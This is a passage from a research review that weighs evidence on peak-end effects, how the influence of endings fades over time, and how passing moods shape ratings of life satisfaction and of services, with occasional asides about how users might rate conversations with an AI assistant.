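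Some of that weight may reflect people's mood when they answered the final questionnaire, which came shortly after the last report, rather than their memory of the four weeks. Scharbert and colleagues suggest that people who find it hard to sum up a month may rely on how they feel at the moment. Steffens and colleagues (2017) found that ratings of the sounds around people were associated with mood at recall as well as with the average, the peaks and the trend, according to *Understanding the relationship between retrospective soundscape attributes and continuous pleasantness and eventfulness* (2026).

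People may also have good reasons to give recent experience more weight. "In general, I feel happy" is a statement about the present, and someone whose life improved two weeks ago can reasonably answer it with those two weeks in mind. When Scharbert and colleagues added each person's trend over the month to the regression, the effects of the last report shrank slightly, and its effect on answers to the past-four-weeks question was no longer significant. They argue that people who give extra weight to peaks and ends may sometimes be making a sensible inference rather than showing a bias.

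### What the wording changed

Scharbert and colleagues considered two theories that made opposite predictions. Under the first, people answer familiar, general questions quickly and by shortcut, so peaks and ends should matter most there. Under the second, people answer specific questions by recalling particular episodes, where peaks and ends stand out, but answer general questions by drawing on their idea of what they are usually like. The results fit neither theory completely. Peaks and ends affected answers to the general question most consistently, but the best day and the best week still affected answers to the most specific one.

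The comparison between the two specific questions is the most trustworthy because people received one or the other at random. Asking people for their average response brought their answers closer to their actual average than asking about the past four weeks did. With the actual average as the only predictor, its standardized weight was 0.71 for the first question and 0.54 for the second, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

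It is less certain that the wording reduced the influence of the ending. The weight of the last report fell from 0.10 to 0.04, but the plausible ranges for the two weights (0.01 to 0.20 and −0.04 to 0.13) overlap substantially. Only the first weight is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ.

The more specific question also reduced exaggeration of bad feelings. People who rated the past four weeks remembered 1.20 standard deviations more anxiety than they had reported at the time, compared with 0.67 for people asked for their average response. For stress, the gaps were 1.13 and 0.46. The wording made no difference for happiness, which both groups remembered as about a third of a standard deviation higher than it had been.

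### Moments, days and weeks

Adding the best and last single reports to the mean significantly improved predictions for only one of the three questions. Adding the best and last days improved predictions for two, and adding the best and last weeks improved them for all three. Scharbert and colleagues point out two statistical reasons for this pattern, so it does not necessarily mean that people remember a good week better than a good moment.

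Each report is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the average person's best report was 5.49. Most people's peaks were therefore a 5 or a 6, so peaks can explain little of why one person's answer is higher than another's. Weekly averages vary more finely, but they also overlap much more with the overall mean. In the samples with five reports a day, a complete record has 140 reports, and the best week contains 35 of them. The best week correlated 0.89 with the mean, compared with 0.57 for the best single report. When two predictors are that similar, a regression cannot estimate their separate weights precisely. For example, the weight of the last week in answers about the past four weeks was 0.20, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.34.

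The way the researchers defined the peak also made them slightly more likely to find an effect. Before analyzing the data, they planned to try two definitions, the highest score and the most extreme score in either direction, and to focus on whichever explained more, which was usually the highest score.

The same weights may not apply to other feelings. For anxiety, peaks mattered more than ends. For stress, ends had no detectable effect. For energy, a higher peak was associated with a lower retrospective rating after controlling for the mean.

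### Good feelings and bad feelings

Part of this inconsistency may come from a difference between positive and negative feelings. In the National Study of Daily Experiences, a telephone survey of American adults, people reported each evening for a week how much of the time they had felt various emotions. On the last evening they answered the same questions about the whole week. The standardized weights below come from 1,812 people. For each feeling, the peak day is the day a person had the most of it.

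| Feelings during the week | Daily average | Peak day | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Negative | 0.63 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

In ratings of the whole week, the last day had extra weight only for positive feelings, and the peak day only for negative ones. This may be because people remember bad experiences better than good ones. The worst day would then stand out, while pleasant days would blur together and people would rely on the most recent one. People rated the last day and the whole week on the same evening, which could have made the two answers more alike. But that should have affected negative feelings too, and the last day had no extra weight for those.

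If conversations with an AI assistant work the same way, a warm goodbye could make users remember more pleasure without making them forget the worst turn. A single satisfaction score would mix the two effects. However, the survey covered weeks of ordinary life, and a user who has just finished a ten-minute chat has much less to forget.

### Whole days

Endings were even weaker predictors in a study of single days. In *Evaluating multiepisode events*, Miron-Shatz (2009) used the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt during each. The participants were 810 people in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark. She compared their overall rating of the day with an average of their episode ratings that gave longer episodes more weight. Three hours at 4 and one hour at 6 would average 4.5, whereas a simple average would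 be 5.

This weighted average best predicted how people rated the day, and the last episode had no special influence. Miron-Shatz also asked people whether the day had included a wonderful or an awful moment. Awful moments affected the overall ratings, and wonderful ones occasionally did. Both mattered more when people compared the day with other days than when they rated it on its own. Li and colleagues cite a similar result for holidays of 2 to 16 days, where the average across 24-hour periods best predicted how happy people remembered being.

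One weakness of the method is that people reconstructed the episodes from memory the next day, so the study compares one kind of retrospective rating with another. Someone who has just gone through the day episode by episode may also be unusually well prepared to average it. The end of a day is also an unusual kind of ending, since brushing one's teeth doesn't conclude the morning's meeting the way a working fix concludes a support chat. Miron-Shatz says researchers should check whether her findings hold for events that, unlike days, have a unified content and goal.

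### A film with an unhappy ending

For *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes that contains both pleasant and unpleasant parts. The viewer sees through the eyes of an android that two scientists have just brought to life. The scientists are delighted at first, but then one of them attacks the other and pulls the android's plug, and the screen goes black.

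The students retold the story, rated how they had felt overall, and then rated each part of their own retelling, which had 11 parts on average. The most pleasant part (the peak) explained 42% of the variation in overall ratings given right after the film, and the average of the parts explained 29%. When the students rated the film again about a week later, the average explained 46% and the peak 24%. The last part did not significantly predict the overall rating either time.

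The students also rated how calm or excited they had felt. The average explained 47% of the variation in the immediate ratings, and the peak and the end each explained less than a quarter. A week later, the average and the peak-end score each explained about 44%.

Strijbosch and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule does not extend to complex experiences like those of everyday life, but their data support a narrower conclusion. They tested each predictor in a separate regression, so the percentages are squared correlations and do not measure what the peak or the end would add once the average is known. With 40 students, a difference between 42% and 29% could also easily be due to chance. Like Miron-Shatz, they relied on ratings reconstructed afterward.

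The average scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that endings count heavily. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated the unpleasant last part of the film 3.8, and their ratings of all the parts averaged 4.9. Yet they rated the whole experience 5.9 right after the film, before rating any of the parts, so the ending did not pull the overall rating below the average of the parts.

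## Why do endings influence memory, and when does their influence fade?

An ending may influence a retrospective rating because it is easy to remember, because people update their opinion as they go, or because last moments tend to differ from earlier ones in some other way. These explanations predict different things about ratings given after a delay. The evidence for ease of recall is strongest when people rate a short sequence within seconds of its end. It is weaker when people judge what something is worth in money, where all the moments, or the first ones, can matter more than the last.

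### Four explanations

In Fredrickson and Kahneman's snapshot model, a few representative moments determine how people rate an experience. The model identifies those moments more clearly than it explains why they matter, and it doesn't specify how long the ending should keep influencing ratings.

In *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues propose that peak-end effects come from ordinary memory. An intense moment is easy to recall because it stands out, and the last moment is easy to recall because it is recent. When people are asked for a rating, they give the most weight to whatever comes to mind most readily.

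People might also judge an experience while it is happening and simply report the result. Li and colleagues describe research in which choices about past experiences fitted a running total that discounts the earlier parts. In a simple version of this idea, each new moment with value x changes the current impression V to

V + α(x − V),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The last moment then has a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), and so on backward. If α is 0.3, the last of seven moments has a weight of 0.30 and the first has a weight of about 0.04.

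The fourth possibility is that endings have no special weight, and that something else about them produces the effect.

| Explanation | Why the end counts | Effect of a short delay filled with another task |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Memory keeps it as a representative moment | None in particular |
| Ease of recall | It is the most recent moment | The end loses influence and earlier moments mostly keep theirs |
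| Running impression | Earlier moments have already faded from the impression | None, because the impression already exists |
| No special weight | Something other than its position matters | Depends on what that is |

### Does coming last matter in itself?

The researchers Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis argued in 2016 that endings are not "inherently" overweighted in memory, meaning that a moment does not gain influence just by being the last one. NYU Stern's *Professor Tom Meyvis' research on memory and the "end effect" is featured* (2016) presents their work as a challenge to a belief that many memory researchers share. Tully and Meyvis replicated findings that look like an end effect, then added evidence that other processes were driving them.

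A better ending can still raise a rating, because endings often differ from other moments in more than their position. The last half-minute of the long cold-water trial brought relief and may also have lowered the average discomfort. In a support chat, users often learn in the last turn whether the fix worked, which affects how much the earlier turns were worth.

Moving the same material to a different position removes most of these differences. When Mah and Bernstein did this with candy and toys, order had no reliable effect. Fredrickson's study of new acquaintances is harder to reconcile with the idea that endings are ordinary moments, because the last conversation predicted people's opinions only if they believed it was the last. But believing this may have changed what the conversation meant to them, so the study isn't clear evidence that position itself matters.

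### Ten seconds of distraction

Aldrovandi and colleagues varied the position of one unpleasant item in otherwise neutral material. In their first experiment, 38 people rated the pleasantness of six-word lists from 0 to 100, then typed the words that came to mind. The unpleasant word lowered the rating more when it came first or last than when it came in the middle. The differences were small, at 0.31 and 0.22 standard deviations. People also recalled the word more often when it came first or last.

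People rated a list 15.7 points below their average for neutral lists when they later recalled its unpleasant word, and 8.5 points below when they did not. A similar difference appeared in a second experiment, in which 113 people did not expect a memory test. These comparisons can't show that recall affected the ratings, because a word that someone finds especially upsetting could both be easier to remember and lower the rating more.

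The third experiment deals with this problem by interfering with memory after each list. On half the trials, 79 people spent ten seconds typing every second letter of the alphabet before they gave their rating. The typing removed the recall advantage of the last word. It also raised pleasantness ratings by about half a standard deviation for lists that ended on an unpleasant word, but hardly changed ratings of the other lists. If people had settled on a rating while reading, the typing should not have affected only one kind of list.

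Aldrovandi and colleagues accept that people may still form an impression as they go and then adjust it using whatever they remember. In their last experiment, 74 people watched short narrated slideshows. An unpleasant slide lowered ratings most when it came at the end, and it had no extra influence when it came at the beginning. The researchers suggest that people silently rehearse unrelated words, which helps them remember the first ones, but have less reason to rehearse a story. A conversation is presumably more like a story in this respect. The experiment did not include a delay, so it can't show how quickly the influence of a story's ending fades.

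### The same effect without feelings

Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues (2025), in *All's Eco‐Friendly That Ends Eco‐Friendly (If Remembered as Such)*, tested the memory explanation on judgments that have little to do with pleasure or pain. People went through imaginary shopping trips in which most foods had a yellow label for medium environmental impact. Some trips also included a green label for low impact or a red one for high impact. People then rated how environmentally friendly the whole trip was, from 1 to 9. Green items raised the rating and red items lowered it, and both had a larger effect when they came last than when they came first.

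In one experiment, 60 people did mental arithmetic before rating half of the trips, and this reduced or removed the advantage of the last item. In another, 32 people solved a problem after every item, and the advantage was about as large as it was without the problems.

Sörqvist and colleagues explain both results by how distinct the items are in time. Suppose each item takes two seconds. When the rating prompt appears, the last item began 2 seconds ago and the one before it 4 seconds ago, so the earlier item is twice as old. Five seconds of arithmetic after every item makes them 7 and 14 seconds old, which is the same ratio. But ten seconds of arithmetic at the end makes them 12 and 14 seconds old, so the last item hardly stands out.

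This explanation also applies to peaks. *All's eco‐friendly that ends eco‐friendly* (Sörqvist, 2024) reports that in earlier experiments on carbon footprints, a group of low-carbon items had a relatively large effect on judgments when it contrasted with the items around it.

Two further experiments in the 2025 paper measured memory directly. When 60 people rated each sequence immediately, they remembered the color of the last label best, and that label also had the most influence on their ratings. Another 60 people did arithmetic before rating, and neither advantage was statistically significant. However, the last label's advantage in the ratings did not differ significantly between the two experiments (p = 0.26). The experiment in which the same people rated trips with and without the delay is stronger evidence that the influence of endings fades.

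In that experiment, ratings of trips with a green or red item also moved closer to ratings of trips without one after the arithmetic, wherever the item had appeared. People seem to have forgotten the unusual item and guessed. A delay that makes a rating less sensitive to the ending may therefore also make it less sensitive to everything else that happened.

An ending may also dominate memory by interfering with memory of what came before it. *Interference of the End* (Shiv, Morewedge and Garbinsky, 2014) found in three experiments on food that how much people remembered enjoying the last part of what they ate determined how soon they wanted it again. They argue that memory of the last mouthfuls, when people are fullest, interferes with memory of the first ones. Interference fits the shopping experiments less well. Arithmetic after every item should have impaired memory of the early items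 most and so made the end more influential, but the end's influence didn't increase.

### Judgments that don't follow recall

If people base a rating on what they can recall, the remembered items should predict it better than the full list. Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*. Participants saw seven two-digit amounts in an invented currency and bid for another random draw from the same source, with real money at stake. They also typed as many of the amounts as they could remember, either before or after bidding.

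Among the 33 people who completed every trial, the average of all seven numbers predicted the bids far better than either the average of the numbers people recalled or a running impression that favors recent numbers. When people had to recall the numbers before bidding, though, the recalled numbers became the better predictor.

Numbers are unusually easy to average as they appear, and the participants knew they would have to price each sequence. The experiment still shows that people can judge a sequence using information they can't retrieve item by item. Memory may influence a judgment most when something makes people search it.

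### When beginnings win

*First impressions or good endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies with 569 people, whose preferences depended on when they were asked. Participants opened boxes at an imaginary garage sale and saw the objects inside one at a time, each with a value. Each box held 20 objects, mostly junk with a few treasures, and every box had the same total value, according to Duke Today's *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it* (2024). The treasures came at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or spread throughout. People earned real money based on the boxes they chose.

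When people judged the boxes shortly after opening them, they strongly preferred those with the treasures at the beginning. Every box was worth $5, but across the first six studies, Sinclair and colleagues found that people valued boxes with early treasures about $0.41 more than boxes with late ones. The difference was statistically reliable in five of the six versions of the task. Boxes with late treasures had no advantage over boxes with evenly spread ones, so there was no sign of an end effect.

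These results are also a problem for the ease-of-recall explanation. People best remembered which objects were valuable when those objects came late, yet they did not value the boxes containing them more. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that early value becomes attached to the box as a whole instead of to the objects. If so, people who remembered the early objects as worth less than they were should have valued the box more highly, but the researchers found no such relationship.

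Other people judged the boxes the next day. They liked a cluster of treasures equally well whether it had come at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, so the early boxes no longer had an advantage over the late ones. Either sleep or the passing of time could explain the change.

In the last study, people who evaluated the boxes soon after opening them continued to prefer early treasures. Evaluating the boxes seems to have fixed a preference that would otherwise have changed overnight.

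A study by Montgomery and Unnava, which Aldrovandi and colleagues summarize, found almost the reverse. People read about a vacation that either improved or got worse. Those who rated it immediately preferred the improving vacation, while those who rated it after a delay preferred the one that got worse. The delay had made the later events harder to recall. Neither Aldrovandi and colleagues nor Sörqvist and colleagues, who used much shorter delays, found that beginnings gained influence.

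Differences between the tasks could explain some of this conflict. The vacation readers rated one sequence and did not know exactly what they would have to judge. The garage-sale shoppers compared several boxes for money, which gave them a reason to form opinions early. They also opened all the boxes before judging any, so the last objects in most boxes were no longer the last they had seen. No experiment here varied these features one at a time, so this is only a plausible explanation.

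### From remembering an episode to knowing about it

People may use different kinds of memory as time passes. *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which people based retrospective ratings on the peak and the end after a short interval but not after a long one. They relied on episodic memory (memory of particular events) after the short interval, and also used semantic memory (general knowledge) after the long one. Geng and colleagues estimate that the change happens between three and seven weeks after the experience.

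In 2002, the psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore described a similar shift in how people report their emotions. People can report a current feeling directly and reconstruct a recent one from details of what happened. When they can no longer recall those details, they rely on beliefs about what such situations, or they themselves, are usually like. Someone who has just finished a chat about a broken printer can recall the wrong driver and the eventual fix. Two months later, they may remember only that the assistant is generally good with printers and rate the chat accordingly. The ending would no longer distort the rating much, but the rating would also reflect little of that conversation.

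Estimates of how long an ending's influence lasts range from seconds to weeks, probably because the materials differ so much. A neutral word or a food label is easy to forget after doing a few sums. The end of a medical procedure is more memorable, and the colonoscopy patients who had a milder ending still remembered less discomfort after their sedatives had worn off. Field studies often don't report how long after the experience people gave their ratings, but Li and colleagues did. Their clinic patients gave ratings a median of 4.1 minutes and a maximum of 26 minutes after the consultation, well within the period in which Geng and colleagues would expect peaks and ends to matter.

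### A rating prompt seconds after the last reply

Suppose an assistant sends its last reply and a rating prompt appears two seconds later. If the snapshot model is right, the last reply will have extra weight, but it would probably have about the same weight an hour later. If the last reply has extra weight because it is easier to recall, its advantage is greatest when the prompt appears, and even a brief interruption could reduce it. However, the last reply is usually still on the screen, while the user may have to scroll to see earlier ones, so its advantage could last as long as the chat window stays open.

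If users keep a running impression, the rating prompt only collects an opinion they already have. The last reply would count most if they discount earlier turns quickly, and a short wait before the prompt would not reduce its influence. If Tully and Meyvis are right, the last turn's influence depends on its content. A reply that finally gets the printer working could change the user's view of the whole conversation. A cheerful goodbye would gain nothing from coming last, though it might still raise the rating by improving the user's mood.

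Ease of recall has the most direct experimental support at this time scale, but the experiments used words, slides and food labels. The garage-sale results suggest that asking for a rating immediately could instead favor an assistant that starts well, particularly if users are comparing several assistants. They also suggest that giving an immediate rating could influence users' opinions of the assistant the next day.

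## Does a passing mood change how satisfied people say they are with their lives?

A cheerful last reply may raise a rating by putting the user in a good mood, even if it has no effect on what the user remembers. The best-known evidence that mood affects ratings comes from very small studies of life satisfaction. In the 1980s, psychologists reported that people were more satisfied with their lives when the sun was shining, when they had just found a coin, or when their soccer team had won. Larger studies suggest that mood has a weak effect on reported life satisfaction and that the weather has practically none.

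### From a feeling to an answer

Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people form their answer on the spot when a survey asks how satisfied they are with their life as a whole. A careful answer would require comparing their work, health, family and much else with some standard, then combining the results. It is easier to notice how they feel at that moment and take the feeling as a sign of how their life is going. They make the comparisons only if they have no pronounced mood or have reason to think the mood is irrelevant. They may also adjust the answer before giving it; for instance, people report higher well-being to an interviewer than on a private form.

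In *Mood as Information*, a look back at their research, Schwarz and Clore (2003) suggest that people can mistake a mood for a reaction to their life without consciously deciding that it is one. People are less likely to misattribute anger, because they usually know what they are angry about.

A rival explanation is that mood affects what people remember. Someone in a bad mood may recall a failed exam and a lost friend more easily than happier events, and then judge their life by this gloomy selection. Both explanations predict that people in a bad mood will report lower satisfaction, but they differ on what happens when someone points out the cause of the mood. A simple way to write the rating is

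rating = w × mood + (1 − w) × everything else that comes to mind,

where *w* is the weight of the mood. If people use their mood as information, learning that the rain caused it should reduce *w*, perhaps to zero. If mood works through memory, it changes the second part of the equation, and learning about the rain should make no difference. A failed exam is just as bad whatever brought it to mind.

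### A strange room and a rainy week

Schwarz and Clore tested this prediction in two experiments, reported in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In the first, 61 undergraduates came to a small soundproofed room for what they believed was a study of memory for sounds. The researchers told some of them that earlier participants had felt depressed and tense in the room, told others that earlier participants had felt elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. The students listened to short piano sequences, spent the 25 minutes before a memory test describing a happy or sad event from their lives in vivid detail, and then rated their life satisfaction.

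Students who had described a happy event reported more satisfaction with their lives than those who had described a sad one. But when students could blame the room for their bad mood, the mood no longer lowered their ratings, even though they had just spent a long time recalling something sad. This is hard to explain if mood affects ratings only through what people remember.

The second experiment used the weather, and *Stimmung als Information* (Schwarz, 1987), a German monograph on this research, describes it in detail. Interviewers called students at the University of Illinois and pretended to be calling from Chicago. Of the 93 people who answered, 84 took part. The interviewers made the sunny-day calls on the first two sunny spring days after a long gray period, and the rainy-day calls several days into a new spell of bad weather. They either did not mention the weather, asked about it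 in passing, or said that the study was about how weather affects mood. The table shows average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Weather not mentioned | Asked about in passing | Presented as the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny days | 6.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Rainy days | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

When the interviewer did not mention the weather, people were 1.7 points less satisfied with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones. When the interviewer did mention it, the difference almost disappeared. People rated their current mood at 5.4 on average on rainy days and 7.5 on sunny ones, and mentioning the weather did not reliably change this, so they apparently still felt worse in the rain but stopped treating that mood as evidence about their lives.

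Five of the six averages in the table lie between 6.6 and 7.2. Both the effect of the weather and its disappearance therefore depend on the sixth group, about 14 people whom interviewers called on rainy days without mentioning the weather. With groups that small, the true difference between sunny and rainy days could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.0 points. The similar result in the soundproofed room makes a fluke less likely, but that experiment had only about ten people per group.

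The results also support only half of the prediction. Pointing out the cause of a good mood should have lowered people's ratings, but it didn't in either experiment. Schwarz and Clore suggested that most people usually feel mildly good, so a bad mood needs explaining and a good one doesn't. They then expected sad people to be too busy explaining their mood to think carefully about other things. In later experiments, however, sad people examined persuasive arguments more closely than happy people did, and Schwarz and Clore revised this part of their theory.

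Schwarz also considered that people may like to think well of their lives, and so accept an excuse for a bad mood but not for a good one. A simpler explanation for the weather experiment is that the sunshine may not have raised people's ratings, which would have left nothing to correct. In the table, people called on a sunny day without any mention of the weather were no more satisfied than the groups whose attention was on it.

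### A coin, a soccer match and a smelly laboratory

Schwarz's coin experiment had 16 participants, all students using the photocopiers in a university library. Eight found a dime, enough to pay for two copies, that a researcher had left on the machine. An interviewer who did not know which students had found a coin then asked all of them about their lives. Those who had found one rated their satisfaction at 6.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6 for the others. The difference (p < 0.10) was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

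Schwarz and Strack later described finding a dime as enough to raise people's life satisfaction temporarily, but this experiment cannot establish that. It also cannot show that mood was responsible because, as Schwarz pointed out, finding the coin could have reminded students of other strokes of luck.

In *Soccer, rooms, and the quality of your life*, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987) tested whether mood affects broad judgments more than narrow ones. They telephoned 55 German men after live broadcasts of two 1982 World Cup matches. The men were more satisfied with their lives when the German team had won, but the result had no effect on their satisfaction with their work or income. The researchers proposed that people rely less on their mood when judging their income because they have clearer standards for it than for their life as a whole.

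In the other study, 22 women answered questions either in a friendly office or in a small, dirty, noisy, overheated laboratory with flickering lights and a bad smell. Those in the laboratory said they were less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their housing, presumably because almost any home seemed nice by comparison. If this result is reliable, it is good evidence that an unpleasant setting doesn't just make people answer every question more negatively.

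Schwarz and Strack describe another test that separates the effect of a memory's content from the effect of the mood it creates. Participants wrote about a good or bad event from their past, either vividly over one or two pages, which changed their mood, or in only a few words, which did not. They then rated their well-being on an 11-point scale.

| Description of the event | After a good event | After a bad event |
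|---|---|---|
| Long and vivid | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| A few words | 6.8 | 8.4 |

When recalling a past event changed people's mood, they reported more satisfaction with their lives in a good mood and less in a bad one. When it didn't change their mood, they seem to have compared their present lives with the event, so a bad past event made the present look better. A survey that reminds people of something pleasant without changing their mood could therefore lower their ratings.

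### Nine larger experiments

The two experiments from 1983 and the three from 1987 had 238 participants in total. The review *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes an effort by Yap and colleagues (2017) to find every study of how mood affects life satisfaction. These studies averaged only 11 people per group. An experiment with groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 1.25 standard deviations or larger. Like the small gift experiments, such studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, and researchers at the time seldom published studies that failed to detect one.

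Yap and colleagues then ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most found no statistically significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones. The combined effect across all nine was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average in the earlier research. On the weather experiment's scale, 0.15 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point.

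It would take about 700 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. If the replications had 55 to 110 per group, a nonsignificant result from any one of them doesn't rule out an effect that small, but each would almost certainly have detected an effect of a full standard deviation. Together, the replications are strong evidence against the large effects in the early studies and weak evidence for a small one.

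Lucas adds that the early effects were suspiciously large for another reason. If an event affects life satisfaction only by changing people's mood, then, in standard deviations,

effect on satisfaction = effect on mood × effect of mood on satisfaction.

If reported satisfaction rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of mood, an event that raises mood by one standard deviation should raise satisfaction by 0.3. The early studies typically reported effects on satisfaction of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, which are as large as the usual effects of mood inductions on mood, or larger. Mood alone could produce such effects only if reported satisfaction depended so closely on mood that differences in people's actual lives hardly mattered.

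The weather experiment has the same problem. When interviewers did not mention the weather, people rated their happiness with their lives 2.4 points lower on rainy days (5.0 compared with 7.4). Across the whole experiment, rain lowered their current mood by only 2.1 points on a scale of the same length. It is hard to see how rain could affect satisfaction except through mood, whereas vivid memories could also affect it through their content.

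A failed replication is less informative if the procedure did not change anyone's mood. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, however, researchers did change people's moods, but this hardly affected what people reported about their work, health and personality.

### A million answers and the weather

Researchers can study much larger samples by matching the date and place of survey interviews with weather records. Two such studies found no effect of weather on life satisfaction. Feddersen and colleagues used about 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey, and Lucas and Lawless (2013) used answers from about a million Americans.

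In *Small Telescopes*, a paper on evaluating replications, Uri Simonsohn treated two such studies as failures to replicate the 1983 weather result. After another researcher objected that the designs differed, Simonsohn considered three differences between the original experiment and the Australian study in *Rain & Happiness* (2015).

The original calls took place on days that seemed especially likely to affect people's moods, while the Australian interviews took place throughout the year. The first sunny day of spring may well cheer people up more than one of many sunny days in summer. But Simonsohn argues that the original effect came from the rainy days, which were fairly ordinary because they followed other rainy days. Lucas and Lawless also found that the weather didn't matter more when it was unusual for the season or different from the days before.

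The Australians had also answered many other questions before the one about life satisfaction. They might already have attributed their mood to something in those questions, so that it influenced the later answer less. Simonsohn replies that the Illinois students had also spent hours in the sun or rain, and had presumably judged plenty of things, before the phone rang. He concedes that the weather's effect might wear off as people make judgments and return later in the day, but too slowly to return within a single interview. Nobody seems to have tested this, so it remains the best defense of the original result.

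The third difference is that the Australian sample was national rather than a group of students. A more varied sample could hide a real effect, but life-satisfaction ratings varied slightly less in the Australian data (standard deviation 1.52) than in the original (1.69). Comparing people with themselves over time also removed about half of the remaining variation. With that much data, even an effect of a few hundredths of a point should have been detectable.

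Simonsohn also points out that the original estimate of 1.7 points for a rainy day would be a very large effect. On the same scale, the difference in reported life satisfaction between people who married within the past year and people who were widowed is only about 1.5 points.

Schwarz replied that the 1983 experiment was about misattributing moods, not about weather or life satisfaction, and that the supposed replications had not measured mood. Simonsohn answered that researchers can test whether rain lowers reported satisfaction without measuring mood, but he accepted that a negative result would not refute the theory.

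The survey results contradict the claim that ordinary weather has a noticeable effect on reported life satisfaction. But they are a poor test of whether people use their moods as information, because the weather may hardly affect moods at all. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, writes that most research has failed to find an effect of weather on mood, though people firmly believe in one. If he is right, surveys could find no effect of weather on satisfaction even if mood strongly influenced people's answers. But then the 2.1-point difference in mood in the original experiment is surprising, and chance may have exaggerated that too.

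Sunshine may still have a very small effect. *Can sunshine make you happier* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of a very large Chinese dataset in which people were slightly more satisfied with their lives on sunnier days. In samples this large, a difference can be statistically reliable but too small to matter.

### How stable the answers are

If people based their life satisfaction ratings largely on their current mood, the ratings should rise and fall with it. Eid and Diener (2004) measured both several times over three months. According to Lucas, they found that moods changed considerably while life satisfaction did not, and that temporary changes in satisfaction were only weakly related to changes in mood. This is perhaps the most useful evidence about ordinary surveys, since the researchers measured people's existing moods instead of inducing them. But participants might have tried to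 repeat their earlier answers, which would make satisfaction look more stable than it was.

Life-satisfaction ratings are far from perfectly stable. Schwarz and Strack note that when interviewers ask the same question twice within an hour, the answers correlate at no more than 0.60. They take this as a sign that people construct their answers from whatever is on their minds. A later study that Lucas describes found almost the same correlation, 0.62. But the first and second answers correlated about equally well with the same people's answers from previous years, at 0.40 to 0.50, so the questions in between seem to have had little effect on the second answer.

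Long-running surveys suggest between a quarter and a third of the variation in answers to a single life-satisfaction question is noise. Mood could account for some of it, along with inattention and uncertainty about whether to rate one's life a 7 or an 8. Eid and Diener's results suggest mood accounts for little of it.

When researchers ask people how they judged their satisfaction with their lives, people often mention their mood. Schwarz and Strack cite a Canadian study in which current feelings made up 41% to 53% of the reasons people gave. However, people are often wrong about what influenced their judgments, and "I feel good" could describe either a passing mood or a settled view of life.

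People may instead know roughly how happy they are before anyone asks. The handbook chapter *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* considers this possibility and two others, that people work through the areas of their life one by one or that they rely on whatever comes to mind. It concludes that people have fairly stable ideas of how happy they are, and that it is somewhat difficult to influence their answers by bringing particular things to mind.

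### The theory, the effect sizes and the surveys

The feelings-as-information theory is still plausible after the failed replications, but it has less support than you might expect for such a well-known theory. Its distinctive prediction, that pointing out the cause of a mood removes the mood's effect, is very hard to test on life satisfaction. If mood changes ratings by only 0.15 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 5,600 people to show reliably that the effect disappears, and the 1983 experiments had 145 in total. A better test would use judgments that mood affects more strongly.

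The early effect sizes are not credible estimates of how much mood usually affects reported life satisfaction. An effect of more than one standard deviation conflicts with the nine replications, the stability of people's answers, and the modest influence most events have on mood. The combined estimate from the replications is a better guide, and it is small enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

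A critique on the blog Replication Index argues that because experiments create situations in which people may rely on their mood, they cannot show how people usually answer surveys of life satisfaction. Even Schwarz and Strack did not expect mood to bias national averages much, because respondents' good and bad days mostly cancel out. They made an exception for events that affect many people at once, such as an important soccer match.

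The order and content of the questions are a bigger concern, because they affect every respondent in the same way. Lucas describes a large study by the economist Angus Deaton in which people reported moderately lower well-being when they were asked about politics first. The effect disappeared when interviewers added a question that turned people's attention back to their own lives. Nobody has established whether the political questions lowered reported well-being by worsening people's moods.

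A passing mood does little to change how satisfied people say they are with their lives, perhaps because they have had years to form an opinion. Someone rating a conversation that ended ten seconds ago has no settled opinion of it, so mood could affect that rating more.

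## Does a passing mood change ratings of a service, a course or a product?

If mood matters more when people have no settled opinion, it should affect ratings of a course or a support chat more than ratings of a whole life. Experiments with chocolate and cookies suggest that it might. The treats raised course ratings by a quarter to two thirds of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.15 for the effect of mood on life satisfaction. But the experiments were small, another study found almost no effect, and treats can raise ratings for reasons other than mood. Cheerful wording from customer-service chatbots, which is more like an assistant's warm goodbye than a treat is, did not reliably raise ratings.

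### Treats from a stranger

In 1978 the psychologist Alice Isen and her colleagues gave small free gifts to people in a shopping mall. In a seemingly unrelated survey, these people rated their own cars and televisions more favorably than people who had received no gift. Isen and her colleagues thought that a good mood had brought good experiences to mind, such as the car starting on cold mornings. Misattribution would explain the result equally well. People know their own cars quite well, so the result is some evidence against the idea that mood matters mainly when an opinion is new.

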